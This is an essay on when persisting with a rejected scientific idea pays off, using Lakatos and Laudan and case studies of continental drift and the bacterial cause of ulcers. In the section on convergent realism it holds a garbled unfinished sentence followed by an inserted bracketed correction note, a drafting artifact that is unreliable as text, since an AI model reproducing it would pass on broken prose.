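# Vindicated and wasted stubbornness in the history of science

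## What makes a minority research programme vindicated or wasted

In most sciences, some researchers work for years on ideas that most of their colleagues think are wrong. A few turn out to be right. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents had moved, and geologists accepted this only in the 1960s. Others spend a career on an idea that yields nothing. The usual example is cold fusion, the claim that atomic nuclei can fuse in a tabletop apparatus near room temperature, which two chemists announced in 1989.

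Researchers have to decide whether to continue a minority programme before anyone knows if it will be vindicated or wasted. Suppose most of a researcher's colleagues tell her that her line of work is hopeless. After five years, she wants to know whether past cases offer any reason to work on it for five more. A friend will bring up Wegener and a sceptic will bring up cold fusion, but neither example helps her much, because each is a single case chosen after its outcome was clear.

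The question comes up often in AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Its research agendas are young, and researchers disagree about which have any chance of working. Several are slow to test because they concern AI systems that nobody has built yet. People with an unpopular agenda therefore look to the history of other sciences for guidance.

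### What the labels mean

The term "research programme" comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), who applied it to a sequence of theories that share the same central claims. In a slightly wider sense, the term covers a core claim and the experiments, supporting assumptions and people organised around that claim.

The helper assumptions matter because scientists can hardly ever test a core claim alone. To predict from Newton's laws what will be visible tonight, an astronomer has to add the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. If the prediction fails, logic shows only that at least one of the laws or added assumptions is false. Lakatos called the central claims the "hard core" and the added assumptions the "protective belt", and said that scientists normally keep the core and adjust the belt. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*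 (2016), a Newtonian who sees a planet stray from its expected ellipse looks for another body pulling on it before doubting gravity. Lakatos thought this was often rational, and judged a programme by what its adjustments predicted. A programme is "progressive" if its successive versions predict surprising new facts and some of these predictions come true, and "degenerating" if the new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions fail.

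A research programme is in the minority when most specialists in its field at the time reject or ignore its core claim. A claim that the public mocks but specialists favour does not qualify. Persistence means continuing to work on a programme after the field has judged against it, so someone with a new idea that nobody has examined yet is not persisting.

Three labels describe how such programmes end up. A programme is vindicated if its core claim is later established by evidence that its former opponents accept. Agreement among the programme's own members is not enough. Some opponents never change their minds, so the definition doesn't require all of them to, but people who had rejected the claim must come to rely on it in their own work.

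A programme is wasted if long effort fails to establish its core claim and it leaves little else of use. A programme with a false core claim is not wasted if it leaves behind instruments, data or good questions that other people need.

A programme is unresolved if nobody has established its core claim and its supporters have not given it up. This label can overlap with "wasted", since a few people may spend decades on a claim that has produced nothing. The overlap is hard to remove because, as Lakatos insisted, degenerating programmes sometimes recover, and there is no rule for how long an unproductive effort must last before it counts as wasted. "Wasted" is therefore best read as a verdict on the record up to a certain date, and "vindicated" will probably be the more stable label.

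All of these tests rest on what specialists accept, and specialists can be wrong. In 1980 the medical consensus was that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. Fleisher (2022) points out in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* that doctors had good grounds for this view, since much research supported it, treatments based on it worked reasonably well, and a landmark study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Yet bacteria turned out to cause many ulcers. Some philosophers generalise from cases like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, they argue that history is full of theories that made successful predictions but that scientists later abandoned as false, so nobody should be confident in today's successful theories either.

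If that argument is sound, "vindicated" is provisional too. This does only limited damage to a comparison of past programmes, though. The evidence that continents move is now far stronger than any evidence either side had in Wegener's day, and that is enough to call continental drift vindicated.

The same debate has a second lesson. Philosophers who think that successful theories are roughly true often answer the historical argument by splitting old theories into parts. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, which *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2022)

 

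[Correction: the unfinished sentence above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The paragraph continues as follows.]

*A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* describes a common strategy of picking out the parts of a false theory that produced its successes and arguing that those parts were at least approximately true. Wegener's theory can be divided this way. His core claim that the continents had moved was right, but they had not pushed through the ocean floor as he supposed.

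Anyone who chooses the core claim after the outcome is clear can narrow it until almost any programme looks vindicated. A fair judgement uses the core claim as its supporters stated it while the dispute was still open.

### Working on a claim without believing it

Credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pursuit is working on the claim. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished two decisions that people tend to confuse. To accept a theory is to choose it from among its rivals and treat it "as if it were true". To pursue a theory is to decide to work on it, and Laudan held that scientists often have good reason to pursue theories that are plainly less worthy of belief than their rivals. In *Scientific Promise*, Fischer (2026) explains that the distinction matters because a new theory has had less testing than an old one, so if scientists worked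 only on the best-supported theory, no new theory could gather support.

Scientists do pursue theories they have not accepted. According to Whitt's *Theory Pursuit* (2023), many chemists worked to develop John Dalton's atomic theory through most of the nineteenth century while declining to accept it. Pursuing an idea includes stating it precisely, applying it to new areas and testing its consequences. Duerr and Fischer stress in *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) that none of this commits a person to thinking the idea true.

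Fischer expresses the value of pursuing a project as its expected gain in knowledge minus its cost. In an invented example, a researcher has a credence of 0.1 in a theory her field rejects. A year of work on it costs 3 units. If the theory is true, the year has an even chance of producing proof worth 120 units; if the theory is false, the year produces nothing. Her alternative is a year on the majority's theory, which reliably yields 4 units at the same cost, a net gain of 1.

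The year on the rejected theory is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 120 − 3 = 3 units, so she should work on it even though she thinks it is 90 per cent likely to be false.

A year without proof could be bad luck, but it is also what she would expect if the theory were false. By the ordinary rules of probability, her credence should fall to 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Although the prize and what she gives up by continuing are unchanged, a second year is now worth only 0.16 units, so she should switch.

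Fleisher argues that testing a theory helps inquiry even when the theory is false, because everyone learns something from the result. If a failed year in the example is worth 1 unit for that reason, the advice reverses. The second year then comes to about 1.13, so she should stay for it, but the third year comes out at a loss.

Nobody can do this calculation for a real programme. Fischer notes that knowledge and effort share no common unit, and that in basic research nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. The credence is also suspect, because it comes from the person with the most invested in the idea. The general reasoning still holds. A long shot can be worth pursuing even if it is probably wrong, but the mere possibility that it is true doesn't justify pursuing it for twenty years.

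Laudan proposed that scientists pursue whatever is currently solving new problems fastest. Fischer objects that a brand-new theory has no track record and that a past rate need not continue. The rate also depends on how many people are working, so a minority programme that nobody joins will solve few problems, and its slow progress then looks like a reason not to join.

A field can gain from having three people work on a long shot even if each of them will probably have little to show for it, so what is sensible for the field may not be sensible for each person. "Vindicated" and "wasted" describe how a programme turned out, so a wasted programme may have been a reasonable bet when it began, and a vindicated one may have been a poor bet.

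### Four outcomes

A researcher can persist or give up, and the claim can be right or wrong.

| | The claim was right | The claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Persisted** | Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, on bacteria and ulcers | Fred Hoyle, on the steady-state universe |
| **Gave up** | Ralph Kronig, on electron spin | Dennis Sciama, on the steady-state universe |

The steady-state theory, which Hoyle proposed in 1948 with Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, held that the universe is eternal and unchanging on the largest scales. In 1964 astronomers found the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from a hot early universe. According to the University of Arizona's *How a Wrong Theory Brought Good Results*, Hoyle had asked for such a "fossil record" before he would accept the Big Bang. Yet he kept defending his own theory and, according to Astronomy's *The Steady State*, held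 out until his death.

Sciama, a British cosmologist, wanted the theory to be true just as badly. He spent several years trying to save it from conflicting data. *We Shall Have to Make the Best of It* recounts that he abandoned it in 1966 because of increasingly reliable evidence on how quasars, very bright and distant objects, are distributed. In an interview with the American Institute of Physics, he described plotting that distribution with Martin Rees. He had begun the work intending to defend the theory. Although the theory was wrong, his attempt to rescue it was not wasted, because it produced evidence that cosmologists could use.

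In 1925 Kronig, then a young physicist, had the idea that electrons spin. He took it to Wolfgang Pauli, who ridiculed it as clever but unconnected with reality, and Kronig did not publish. Some months later two students in Leiden, George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit, had the same idea and nearly dropped it too. According to Leiden University's *Discovery of electron spin*, Uhlenbeck asked his teacher, Paul Ehrenfest, to hold the paper back after the physicist Hendrik Lorentz raised a serious objection. Ehrenfest had already sent it off, and told the pair that they were "young enough to be able to afford a stupidity".

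The stories that people tell to encourage a stubborn scientist come from the top left box. To judge whether stubbornness is worthwhile, one has to compare those cases with the top right box, where people persisted just as hard and were wrong. The bottom left box, for correct ideas that people gave up too early, is nearly empty in the written record. Historians know about Kronig because Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit published the same idea and, as the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) notes, acknowledged that he was first. If someone drops a correct idea without passing it on, and nobody has it again, no story survives. Kronig's idea also never grew into a programme, which is probably typical of the box. These gaps make any count of successes difficult.

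### Base rates and reference classes

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes people ignoring how similar projects have fared, a mistake that a researcher with an unpopular idea could easily make. In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year the members privately estimated how long the rest would take, and most guessed around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done. Fox thought that about 40 per cent had never finished, and he could recall none that had finished in under seven years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody ever used.

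The similar teams are the reference class, the group of past cases with which one compares a new case. The base rate of failure in that group is 40 per cent. For minority research, the base rate of vindication is the share of all programmes in a defined group that were vindicated. Kahneman treats the base rate as a starting point, which one should then adjust for whatever is special about the case at hand. Fox knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his own forecast until Kahneman asked.

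Kahneman adds that the reference class must be sensible. Minority research programmes resemble one another much less than textbook teams do. If the researcher compares herself with everyone who ever held a view that specialists rejected, her class includes many cranks, and its base rate must be very low. If she compares herself with trained scientists who had published data and whose struggles later filled a book, the rate will look high, partly because the books were written because those scientists succeeded. Her own case belongs somewhere between these two groups, and her starting estimate depends heavily on where she draws the line.

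## Continental drift from 1912 to the 1960s

On 6 January 1912 Alfred Wegener told the Geological Association in Frankfurt, in a lecture, that today's continents are fragments of one older landmass that had broken up and drifted apart. He was a 31-year-old German meteorologist who had written a respected textbook on the atmosphere, and he had been reading geology seriously for about four months.

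Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, traces the idea of continental drift to the geographer Abraham Ortelius, who wrote in 1596 that earthquakes and floods had torn America away from Europe and Africa. The American geologist Frank Taylor published a version in 1910. Wegener collected a wider range of evidence than either of them.

### Wegener's argument

Around the end of 1910, Wegener noticed in a colleague's new atlas that the east coast of South America seemed to fit the west coast of Africa. The fit improved when he compared the underwater edges of the continents instead of the shorelines. He did nothing more about it until the autumn of 1911, when he came across a survey of the strong similarities between the ancient plants and animals of Brazil and Gabon. Geologists already knew of many such similarities and usually explained them by supposing that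 land bridges had once crossed the oceans and then sunk.

Wegener thought that land bridges could not sink, because the Earth's crust floats on denser material below, as an iceberg floats in water. This principle is called isostasy. Continents stand high because they are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor, and a bridge of the same light rock could not have sunk. If animals had crossed and no bridge had sunk, the continents must once have lain side by side. Wegener made this argument in a letter to the climatologist Wladimir Köppen, who had gently advised him not to stray too far from his own subject.

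He then checked what else the assumption would explain. Old mountain belts that break off at one edge of the Atlantic continue on the other side. The best evidence was the debris and scratched rock that glaciers had left in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia during an ice age that peaked about 280 million years ago. With the continents in their present places, ice would have covered most of the Southern Hemisphere, yet the northern continents had no verified glacial deposits of that age. When Wegener moved the southern continents together around a pole near the tip of Africa, the glacial traces fit within an area no larger than the ice sheets of the recent ice ages covered. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, he and Köppen later plotted ancient deserts and jungles on the same maps, and these also formed a simple pattern.

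Wegener could offer little explanation of why continents would move. He wrote that geologists would have to establish that the movements were real before they could hope to find the causes.

### What he got wrong

Wegener proposed that the tides and a weak force directed away from the poles push the continents. The English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed with a few calculations that these forces are far too small.

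Wegener also relied on a bad measurement. In 1912 he believed that continental rock melts at a temperature 200 to 300 degrees higher than the rock beneath it, so the lower rock could be soft while the continents stayed solid. He dropped the claim from the 1922 edition of his book, *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, but kept the picture it had supported, in which continents push through the ocean floor like ships. By 1929 laboratory work had made clear that most quartz-bearing rocks, which are typical of continents, melt at lower temperatures than basalt.

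Wegener's most damaging error was his estimate of how fast the continents move. Mammoths and other steppe animals had lived in central Europe during the warm intervals of the recent ice ages. Wegener inferred that the climate there had been dry and continental, with no ocean nearby, and so that Greenland had only just separated from Europe. This implied that Greenland was moving away at about 2 metres a year, fast enough to measure. The separation is at least a hundred times older than he thought, and the true rate is about a hundred times slower.

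Drift failed two tests that could not have detected it. Between 1925 and 1933 astronomers measured longitudes in an international campaign and found no significant movement, because their instruments could not detect a few centimetres a year over so short a time. In 1943 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson used the distribution of fossil mammals to argue against drift. But the Atlantic had opened well before the period his fossils covered, so they could not show whether it had opened at all.

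### Why geologists rejected it

The serious debate began after 1922, when translations of Wegener's book appeared in several languages. Geologists had no secure theory at the time. In the nineteenth century most had believed that the Earth was cooling and shrinking and that mountains were wrinkles on its surface. In *Continental Drift*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes describes three findings that had ruined this theory by the early twentieth century. The folded rocks of the Alps and the Appalachians would have required impossible amounts of shrinking, isostasy showed that continents could not turn into ocean floor, and radioactivity supplied the Earth with new heat.

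Reactions to Wegener differed by country. *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007) reports that German responses ranged from violent rejection to active acceptance, while French geologists were sceptical. The Americans were the most hostile. According to *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, from the National Center for Science Education, this was because few North American geologists worked in the Southern Hemisphere, where the best evidence was, so drift solved problems they weren't working on.

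Historians often date American geologists' rejection of drift to a symposium that the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held in New York in 1926. That year Rollin Chamberlin, a geologist at Chicago, listed eighteen objections to the theory. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes the meeting's importance, arguing that American geologists had already discussed drift widely and that a volume published in 1928, which only purported to contain the papers given in New York, had much more effect. On this account the final blow came in 1932, in coordinated articles by two senior geologists, Bailey Willis and Charles Schuchert.

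Willis and Schuchert replaced the broad sunken land bridges with narrow ones like the isthmus of Panama, and proposed that these had risen and later subsided. Oreskes calls this explanation ad hoc, since the only evidence for the vanished isthmuses was the fossils they were supposed to explain. In Lakatos's terms, Willis and Schuchert protected the claim that continents stay put with an auxiliary hypothesis that predicted nothing new. Most of their colleagues accepted the explanation anyway, and drift lost one of its main lines of evidence.

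Oreskes disputes the usual textbook account that geologists rejected drift because nobody could explain what moved the continents. Reginald Daly of Harvard proposed that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly suggested that heat from radioactivity periodically melts the layer beneath the continents and frees them to move. The British geologist Arthur Holmes argued that the same heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer of rock under the crust. He thought these currents rise beneath the mid-ocean ridges, sink at the ocean deeps and carry the continents along between them. Many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause, but opposition in the United States did not weaken.

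Oreskes attributes American geologists' rejection of drift to commitments they already had. They thought a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against each other, and Wegener seemed to them to have chosen one grand theory and then looked for support. They had also predicted gravity across the United States very successfully with John Henry Pratt's model of isostasy, in which the crust varies in density but floats to an even depth. Moving continents would squeeze and thicken the crust in places, which conflicted with Pratt's model. Finally, they interpreted the past by the present. They routinely inferred ancient climate zones from fossils, and such inferences become unsafe if continents and oceans have been rearranged.

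Oreskes's argument works better for the 1930s than for the 1920s. Holmes published his theory of currents at the end of the 1920s, after the New York papers, so the critics of 1926 could not have taken it into account. Jeffreys argued from earthquake waves that the mantle was too stiff for continents to move through it, so anyone who trusted him had a positive reason to think drift impossible, beyond the lack of a known cause. The claim about method also has a problem. Rollin Chamberlin's father had named the method of multiple hypotheses, but the philosopher Ronald Giere has pointed out that the son mainly wanted to defend his father's theory of how the Earth formed. Still, Oreskes is right that a missing mechanism cannot fully explain the rejection of drift. Geologists in the 1960s accepted moving plates first as a description of motion, and they still argue about the forces.

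### Whether drift deserved pursuit

In 2012 the philosophers Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber asked whether continental drift had been worth pursuing, even if geologists had reason not to accept it.

In *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, Fano and Macchia gave drift a starting credence of only 0.05 because it was so speculative. They then estimated how probable each kind of evidence available around 1930 would be if the continents had moved and if they had not.

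| Evidence around 1930 | Probability if drift is true | Probability if drift is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient climates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Similar fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fit of the coasts | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| No direct measurement of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Gravity data that fit Pratt's model | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The product of the ratios is 81, so the starting odds of 0.05 to 0.95 rise to about 4.3 to 1, a credence of 0.81. Fano and Macchia conclude that it was not rational to reject drift in the 1930s, and that it was rational at least to pursue it.

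The figure of 0.81 depends heavily on treating the kinds of evidence as independent. A former land connection of any sort would explain similar fossils and perhaps matching rocks too, and most American geologists thought that isthmuses explained the fossils well. If each ratio of 9 is cut to 3, the final credence drops to 0.14. The calculation may be too harsh on drift elsewhere, since nobody in 1930 could have measured the true rate of movement, so the lack of a measurement was only weak evidence against drift. All these numbers were also chosen with the knowledge that geologists later accepted drift.

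The case for pursuing drift doesn't depend on such precision. The invented researcher in the previous section had good reason to spend a year on her theory at a credence of 0.1, and even 0.14 is higher than that. The tests were also affordable. One of them, a comparison of rocks on either side of the South Atlantic, needed only one geologist and a travel grant.

Weber and Šešelja's *In defence of rationalist accounts of the continental drift debate* (2020), a reply to Pellegrini, argues that scientists had a positive reason to oppose Wegener, because accepted physics made his theory implausible. It also argues that the theory geologists accepted in the 1960s differed from his in crucial respects and solved more problems. In *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (2022), Pellegrini answers that this shows only which theory a philosopher would prefer now,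 not what persuaded the people involved. He sees the dispute as a long contest between two styles of thought, "fixism" and "mobilism", that went well beyond geology, and he thinks mobilism won largely because its supporters came to hold university posts.

Pellegrini is right that nobody can infer a scientist's motives from the merits of a theory. But Jeffreys and the other critics did publish the physical objections that Weber and Šešelja describe, so these were not just a later reconstruction. On the evidence available in 1930, a geologist could reasonably have declined to believe Wegener. The contempt that discouraged others from investigating continental drift is much harder to defend.

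### Who kept the idea alive

Wegener spent perhaps half his time on drift. In 1924 he became professor of meteorology and geophysics at Graz, and in November 1930 he died on the Greenland ice while returning from a supply journey to a research station. His students went with him to Greenland but did not take up geology. After the mid-1920s hardly anyone pursued drift with his persistence.

Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, compared the rocks of South America with the African ones he knew, explicitly to test Wegener's claims, and found strong support for them. He did this on a 1923 expedition that Daly had persuaded the Carnegie Institution of Washington to pay for. In 1937 he published *Our Wandering Continents*, a thorough survey of the evidence, which had little effect in North America. According to *What kind of revolution occurred in geology* (1981), his version of drift began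 with two supercontinents instead of one. Supporting drift did not ruin his career, as he received the Murchison Medal in 1933 and became a Fellow of the Royal Society.

Supporting drift did not ruin Holmes either, who was one of the leading British geologists of his time. He published a textbook chapter on drift in 1944, when the idea was at its least popular (Krill, *Not Getting the Drift*). Daly defended drift as a professor at Harvard.

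Samuel Warren Carey, at the University of Tasmania, took up continental drift in the 1950s. He proposed that Spain and Portugal had rotated, opening the Bay of Biscay, and described the tracks of volcanic rock that the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson later used to show how the ocean floor moves. Around 1959 and 1960 he appealed directly to North American geologists. In *The Validation of Continental Drift*, Gould recalls that when he was a student at Columbia University, his professor led a room of loyal students in jeering at a visiting Australian supporter of drift.

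These men had secure posts, and most worked far from the centre of the opposition. The risk was greater for younger people. In *A harbinger of plate tectonics*, John Dewey (2015) repeats the common saying that supporting drift in the United States before the 1960s doomed an academic career in geology. When he was a young lecturer at Cambridge in the late 1960s, Jeffreys and a colleague advised him to drop the "nonsense" or it would ruin his career. He ignored them and prospered, but how many others took such advice is unknown.

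### The evidence that settled it

The revival began with the magnetism of rocks. When lava cools, its iron minerals line up with the Earth's magnetic field and keep that direction. The field runs level with the ground at the equator and plunges straight down at the magnetic poles. If it resembles the field of a bar magnet along the Earth's axis, the angle of dip *I* and the latitude *λ* obey

tan *I* = 2 tan *λ*

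so a rock whose magnetism dips at 49 degrees formed at a latitude of about 30 degrees. The horizontal direction of the magnetism shows which way the pole lay. Together these give the position of the ancient pole relative to the rock.

Researchers could trace how the pole seemed to wander by measuring the magnetism of rocks of different ages from one continent. Either the pole or the continent may have moved to produce such a path, but comparing paths from different continents removes the ambiguity. All continents share the same north magnetic pole at any one time, so the paths would coincide if the continents had never moved relative to each other.

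Between 1954 and 1960, two British groups, led by Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn, calculated past positions of the magnetic pole from rocks on several continents. At first they found it easier to believe that only the pole had moved. By the late 1950s, results from India and Australia did not match those from elsewhere, which suggested that the continents had moved. Dewey thinks that Runcorn and the palaeomagnetist Edward Irving had already demonstrated this clearly. Most geologists were unconvinced, according to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*. The evidence left some room for doubt, because later heating can remagnetise a rock and the formula for calculating the pole's position assumes that the ancient field had the same simple shape as today's.

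The American geologist Harry Hess took the results seriously. In a paper he called "geopoetry", which circulated before its publication in 1962, he proposed that hot mantle rises under the mid-ocean ridges, forms new ocean floor there and pushes the older floor aside until it sinks back at the ocean trenches. Robert Dietz published a similar account in 1961 and named the process sea-floor spreading. It was close to what Holmes had proposed thirty years earlier. It also avoided Jeffreys's main objection, that weak continents could not plough through a strong ocean floor, because a moving floor could carry the continents with it.

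In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge published a test of the idea, which Lawrence Morley in Canada had thought of independently. Geophysicists had found that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so that north becomes south. If new floor forms continuously at a ridge and is magnetised in the direction of the field at the time, the floor should consist of stripes of normal and reversed rock, parallel to the ridge and symmetrical on either side of it. The widths of the stripes should follow from the dates of the reversals. If the floor moves away from the ridge at 2 centimetres a year, for instance, a reversal a million years ago should appear as a boundary 20 kilometres out on each side.

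To check this, researchers needed an independent calendar of reversals. By 1964 Allan Cox, Richard Doell and Brent Dalrymple had begun to build one by dating volcanic rocks from islands and continents and measuring the direction of their magnetism. Neil Opdyke's group at the Lamont Geological Observatory in New York State then found the same sequence of reversals running down through cores of sea-bed sediment.

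Ships detected the stripes by towing magnetometers, which measure the strength of the magnetic field. The field is slightly stronger than average over normal floor and slightly weaker over reversed floor. In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler, also at Lamont, published a profile that the research ship *Eltanin* had recorded across the ridge between the Pacific and Antarctica. The profile's two halves were near mirror images of each other, and the pattern went back more than ten million years. A model in which the sea floor spreads at one to a few centimetres a year reproduced the pattern. So lavas on land, mud on the sea bed and the ocean floor itself all recorded the same sequence of reversals.

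Researchers presented these results together at a private meeting in New York in November 1966. Michael Rampino reports in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that several attendees left convinced. The magazine later corrected his article to say that the meeting was one step in a long process and had not caused the change in opinion by itself.

Other evidence came in 1965, when Edward Bullard and two colleagues used a computer to fit together the edges of the continents around the Atlantic at a depth of about 900 metres, and found a close match. Dewey stresses that they treated whether continents had moved as a separate question from why. In the same year Wilson predicted that the two sides of certain faults between sections of ridge would slide in the opposite direction to the one the ridge's offset suggests. Lynn Sykes at Lamont confirmed this from earthquake records in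 a 1967 paper.

In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, and independently Jason Morgan, combined all this into plate tectonics. In this theory the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates, each of which rotates about an axis through the Earth's centre. The continents are the parts of the plates that stand above the sea.

### How fast geologists changed their minds

Continental drift took 54 years to gain acceptance, counting from Wegener's lecture to the magnetic profile of 1966, or about 12 years counting from the first magnetic poles of 1954. The profile confirmed the Vine and Matthews paper three years after its publication.

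The best figures on opinion come from a survey of American geologists that Nitecki and colleagues published in 1978, as Pellegrini reports it in his 2019 paper. Of those surveyed, 22 per cent accepted drift before 1961, and about 87 per cent did by 1977. The earlier figure probably relies on geologists' memories of their own views, and it may be too high because those who accepted drift late had a motive to remember accepting it earlier.

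The survey also bears on why they changed their minds, but Pellegrini's two papers contradict each other about what it found. In 2019 he wrote that recent converts and fierce opponents were equally unaware of the new literature, and in 2022 that they were equally well versed in it. The survey's own wording, which he quotes, is only that acceptance was relatively independent of familiarity with the literature. That supports his view that many geologists did not reason through the new papers one by one. It does not show that the evidence was unimportant, because geologists who hadn't read the papers could still reasonably follow colleagues who had.

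Some scientists did change their minds. Wilson was a fixist until the early 1960s. Gould's jeering professor converted two years after the episode at Columbia and happily spent the rest of his career redoing his life's work. Xavier Le Pichon, who worked at Lamont, writes in *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that he and his colleagues adopted the theory because it best explained their measurements.

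Even so, the change was uneven. Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* shows the field divided in April 1967 between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who wanted more. In recollections published by the European Geosciences Union, a geologist who studied in Zurich in the late 1960s says that neither his university nor the one in Bern taught plate tectonics at the time. His professor found the theory interesting but thought it did not work for the Alps. In 1972 the physicist Paul Wesson collected 74 objections to drift and plate tectonics. Maurice Ewing, the founder of Lamont, opposed drift until his death in 1974, although his observatory had produced much of the decisive evidence.

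### What was vindicated, and by whom

Weber and Šešelja point out that geologists never accepted Wegener's theory as he stated it, and the forces, dates and speeds he proposed were mostly wrong. But geologists now accept his core claim of 1912, that the continents had formed one landmass and had since moved apart by large horizontal distances. Nobody had to narrow that claim later, because Wegener had set aside the question of causes. Oreskes adds that plate tectonics largely confirmed the evidence of Wegener and du Toit, and that Holmes's mantle currents are now the generally accepted cause of plate motion.

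Most of the people who established this were geophysicists rather than followers of Wegener, and they had instruments that he never had. The United States Navy's research office had paid for much of the sea-floor survey because it wanted the data for military purposes. The geophysicists did know about continental drift. The palaeomagnetists tested it directly, and Hess revived Holmes's theory. We cannot tell from this one case whether they would have reached the same result if du Toit, Holmes and Carey had given up.

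Hardly any of drift's early defenders lived to see it accepted. Wegener died in 1930, du Toit in 1948, Daly in 1957 and Holmes in 1965, the year before the *Eltanin* profile. Carey was still working, but by then he believed the continents had separated because the Earth was expanding, and he never accepted plate tectonics.

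## The bacterial cause of stomach ulcers

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. Around 1980, ulcers affected about one adult in ten, and doctors treated them by reducing stomach acid. But a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most ulcers. Robin Warren, a pathologist at the Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, and Barry Marshall, a young doctor there, established this and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

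Three philosophers searched the medical literature and found hardly any steady defenders of the bacterial theory of ulcers, though people often assume it had them. Continental drift did have a few in its least popular decades, such as du Toit and Holmes.

### The usual story

In the usual story, two theories of ulcers competed from the late nineteenth century, one that acid eats into the stomach wall and the other that bacteria cause the damage. The bacterial theory had some evidence, because several researchers had seen spiral bacteria in the stomachs of animals and people.

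In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a leading American gastroenterologist, published a study of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with digestive complaints. He found no spiral bacteria in small samples of their stomach lining. He concluded that the bacteria other researchers had reported came from the mouth and had multiplied only in dead tissue or close to ulcers. According to the usual account, doctors believed him, and for almost thirty years hardly anyone looked for a bacterial cause.

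*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) traces this account to Warren and Marshall's own publications. A history that Marshall co-wrote in 2002 describes the bacteriology of the stomach after Palmer as closed to the world "as if frozen in ice".

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman argued that no individual doctor in this story had behaved badly. Each had learned of a large, careful study and sensibly moved to the more promising theory. But they all moved at once, so almost nobody was left working on the bacterial theory to discover Palmer's mistake. Zollman concluded that a field can do better if its members see only some of each other's results, because a misleading study then reaches fewer people and the others keep working on the rival theory. He wanted this variety of views to be temporary, since a field has to settle on an answer eventually.

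### Palmer's mistake

Bacteria are hard to see under a microscope unless a dye colours them. Palmer used haematoxylin and eosin, a standard pair of dyes that shows tissue structure well but colours spiral bacteria only faintly. A silver stain makes them stand out.

Warren and Marshall later measured how much the choice of stain can matter, though they compared silver with the Gram stain, another common method, and not with Palmer's dyes. In *Unidentified Curved Bacilli in the Stomach of Patients with Gastritis* (1984), they report using both stains on samples from 96 patients and finding spiral bacteria in 56. Silver revealed the bacteria in 55 of these patients and the Gram stain in only 33.

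Palmer could have known about the problem. In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* (2014), Šešelja and Straßer argue that doctors in 1954 had good reason to use a silver stain. Researchers already used it routinely to find the spiral bacteria that cause syphilis. In 1940 two doctors, Freedberg and Barron, had reported spiral bacteria in up to 37 per cent of surgically removed stomach specimens and had stressed the importance of the silver stain. Palmer cited their paper but used the other stain. Šešelja and Straßer conclude that his study did not deserve the authority it later gained.

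Palmer may have missed the bacteria partly because he did not expect them, and not only because of his stain. Later pathologists could make them out as faint curved shapes on slides like his. Perhaps half of all Americans carried the bacteria in the 1950s, so someone who looked through more than a thousand samples should have noticed a few.

### Ulcer research before Palmer

If Palmer ended interest in the bacterial theory, researchers must still have been considering it in 1953. Radomski and colleagues tested this by searching PubMed, the main database of medical papers, for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcer. They found 184 separate papers, obtained 163, and excluded one that didn't belong. They converted the remaining 162 to searchable text and looked for "bacter" and "spiroch", which begin words such as "bacterial" and "spirochaete", a term for spiral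 bacteria. They read each passage containing a match to see whether it concerned the cause of ulcers.

Only 4 of the 162 papers named bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. In one of the four, Barber and Franklin (1946) took the bacterial theory seriously. The other three only listed bacteria among many factors.

Radomski and colleagues also counted papers across the whole database, before and after Palmer's study.

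| Papers on "peptic ulcer" that also mention | 1943–1953 | 1954–1964 |
|---|---|---|
| bacteria | 10 | 13 |
| antibiotics | 2 | 8 |
| acid | 71 | 136 |
| vagotomy (an operation to reduce acid) | 234 | 205 |
| All papers on "peptic ulcer" | 2,579 | 3,251 |

Most of the 10 early papers that mention bacteria have nothing to do with the bacterial theory. Some concern infections after an ulcer has burst, for example. About 0.4 per cent of ulcer papers mention bacteria in both periods, so the share shows no sign of a collapse after 1954.

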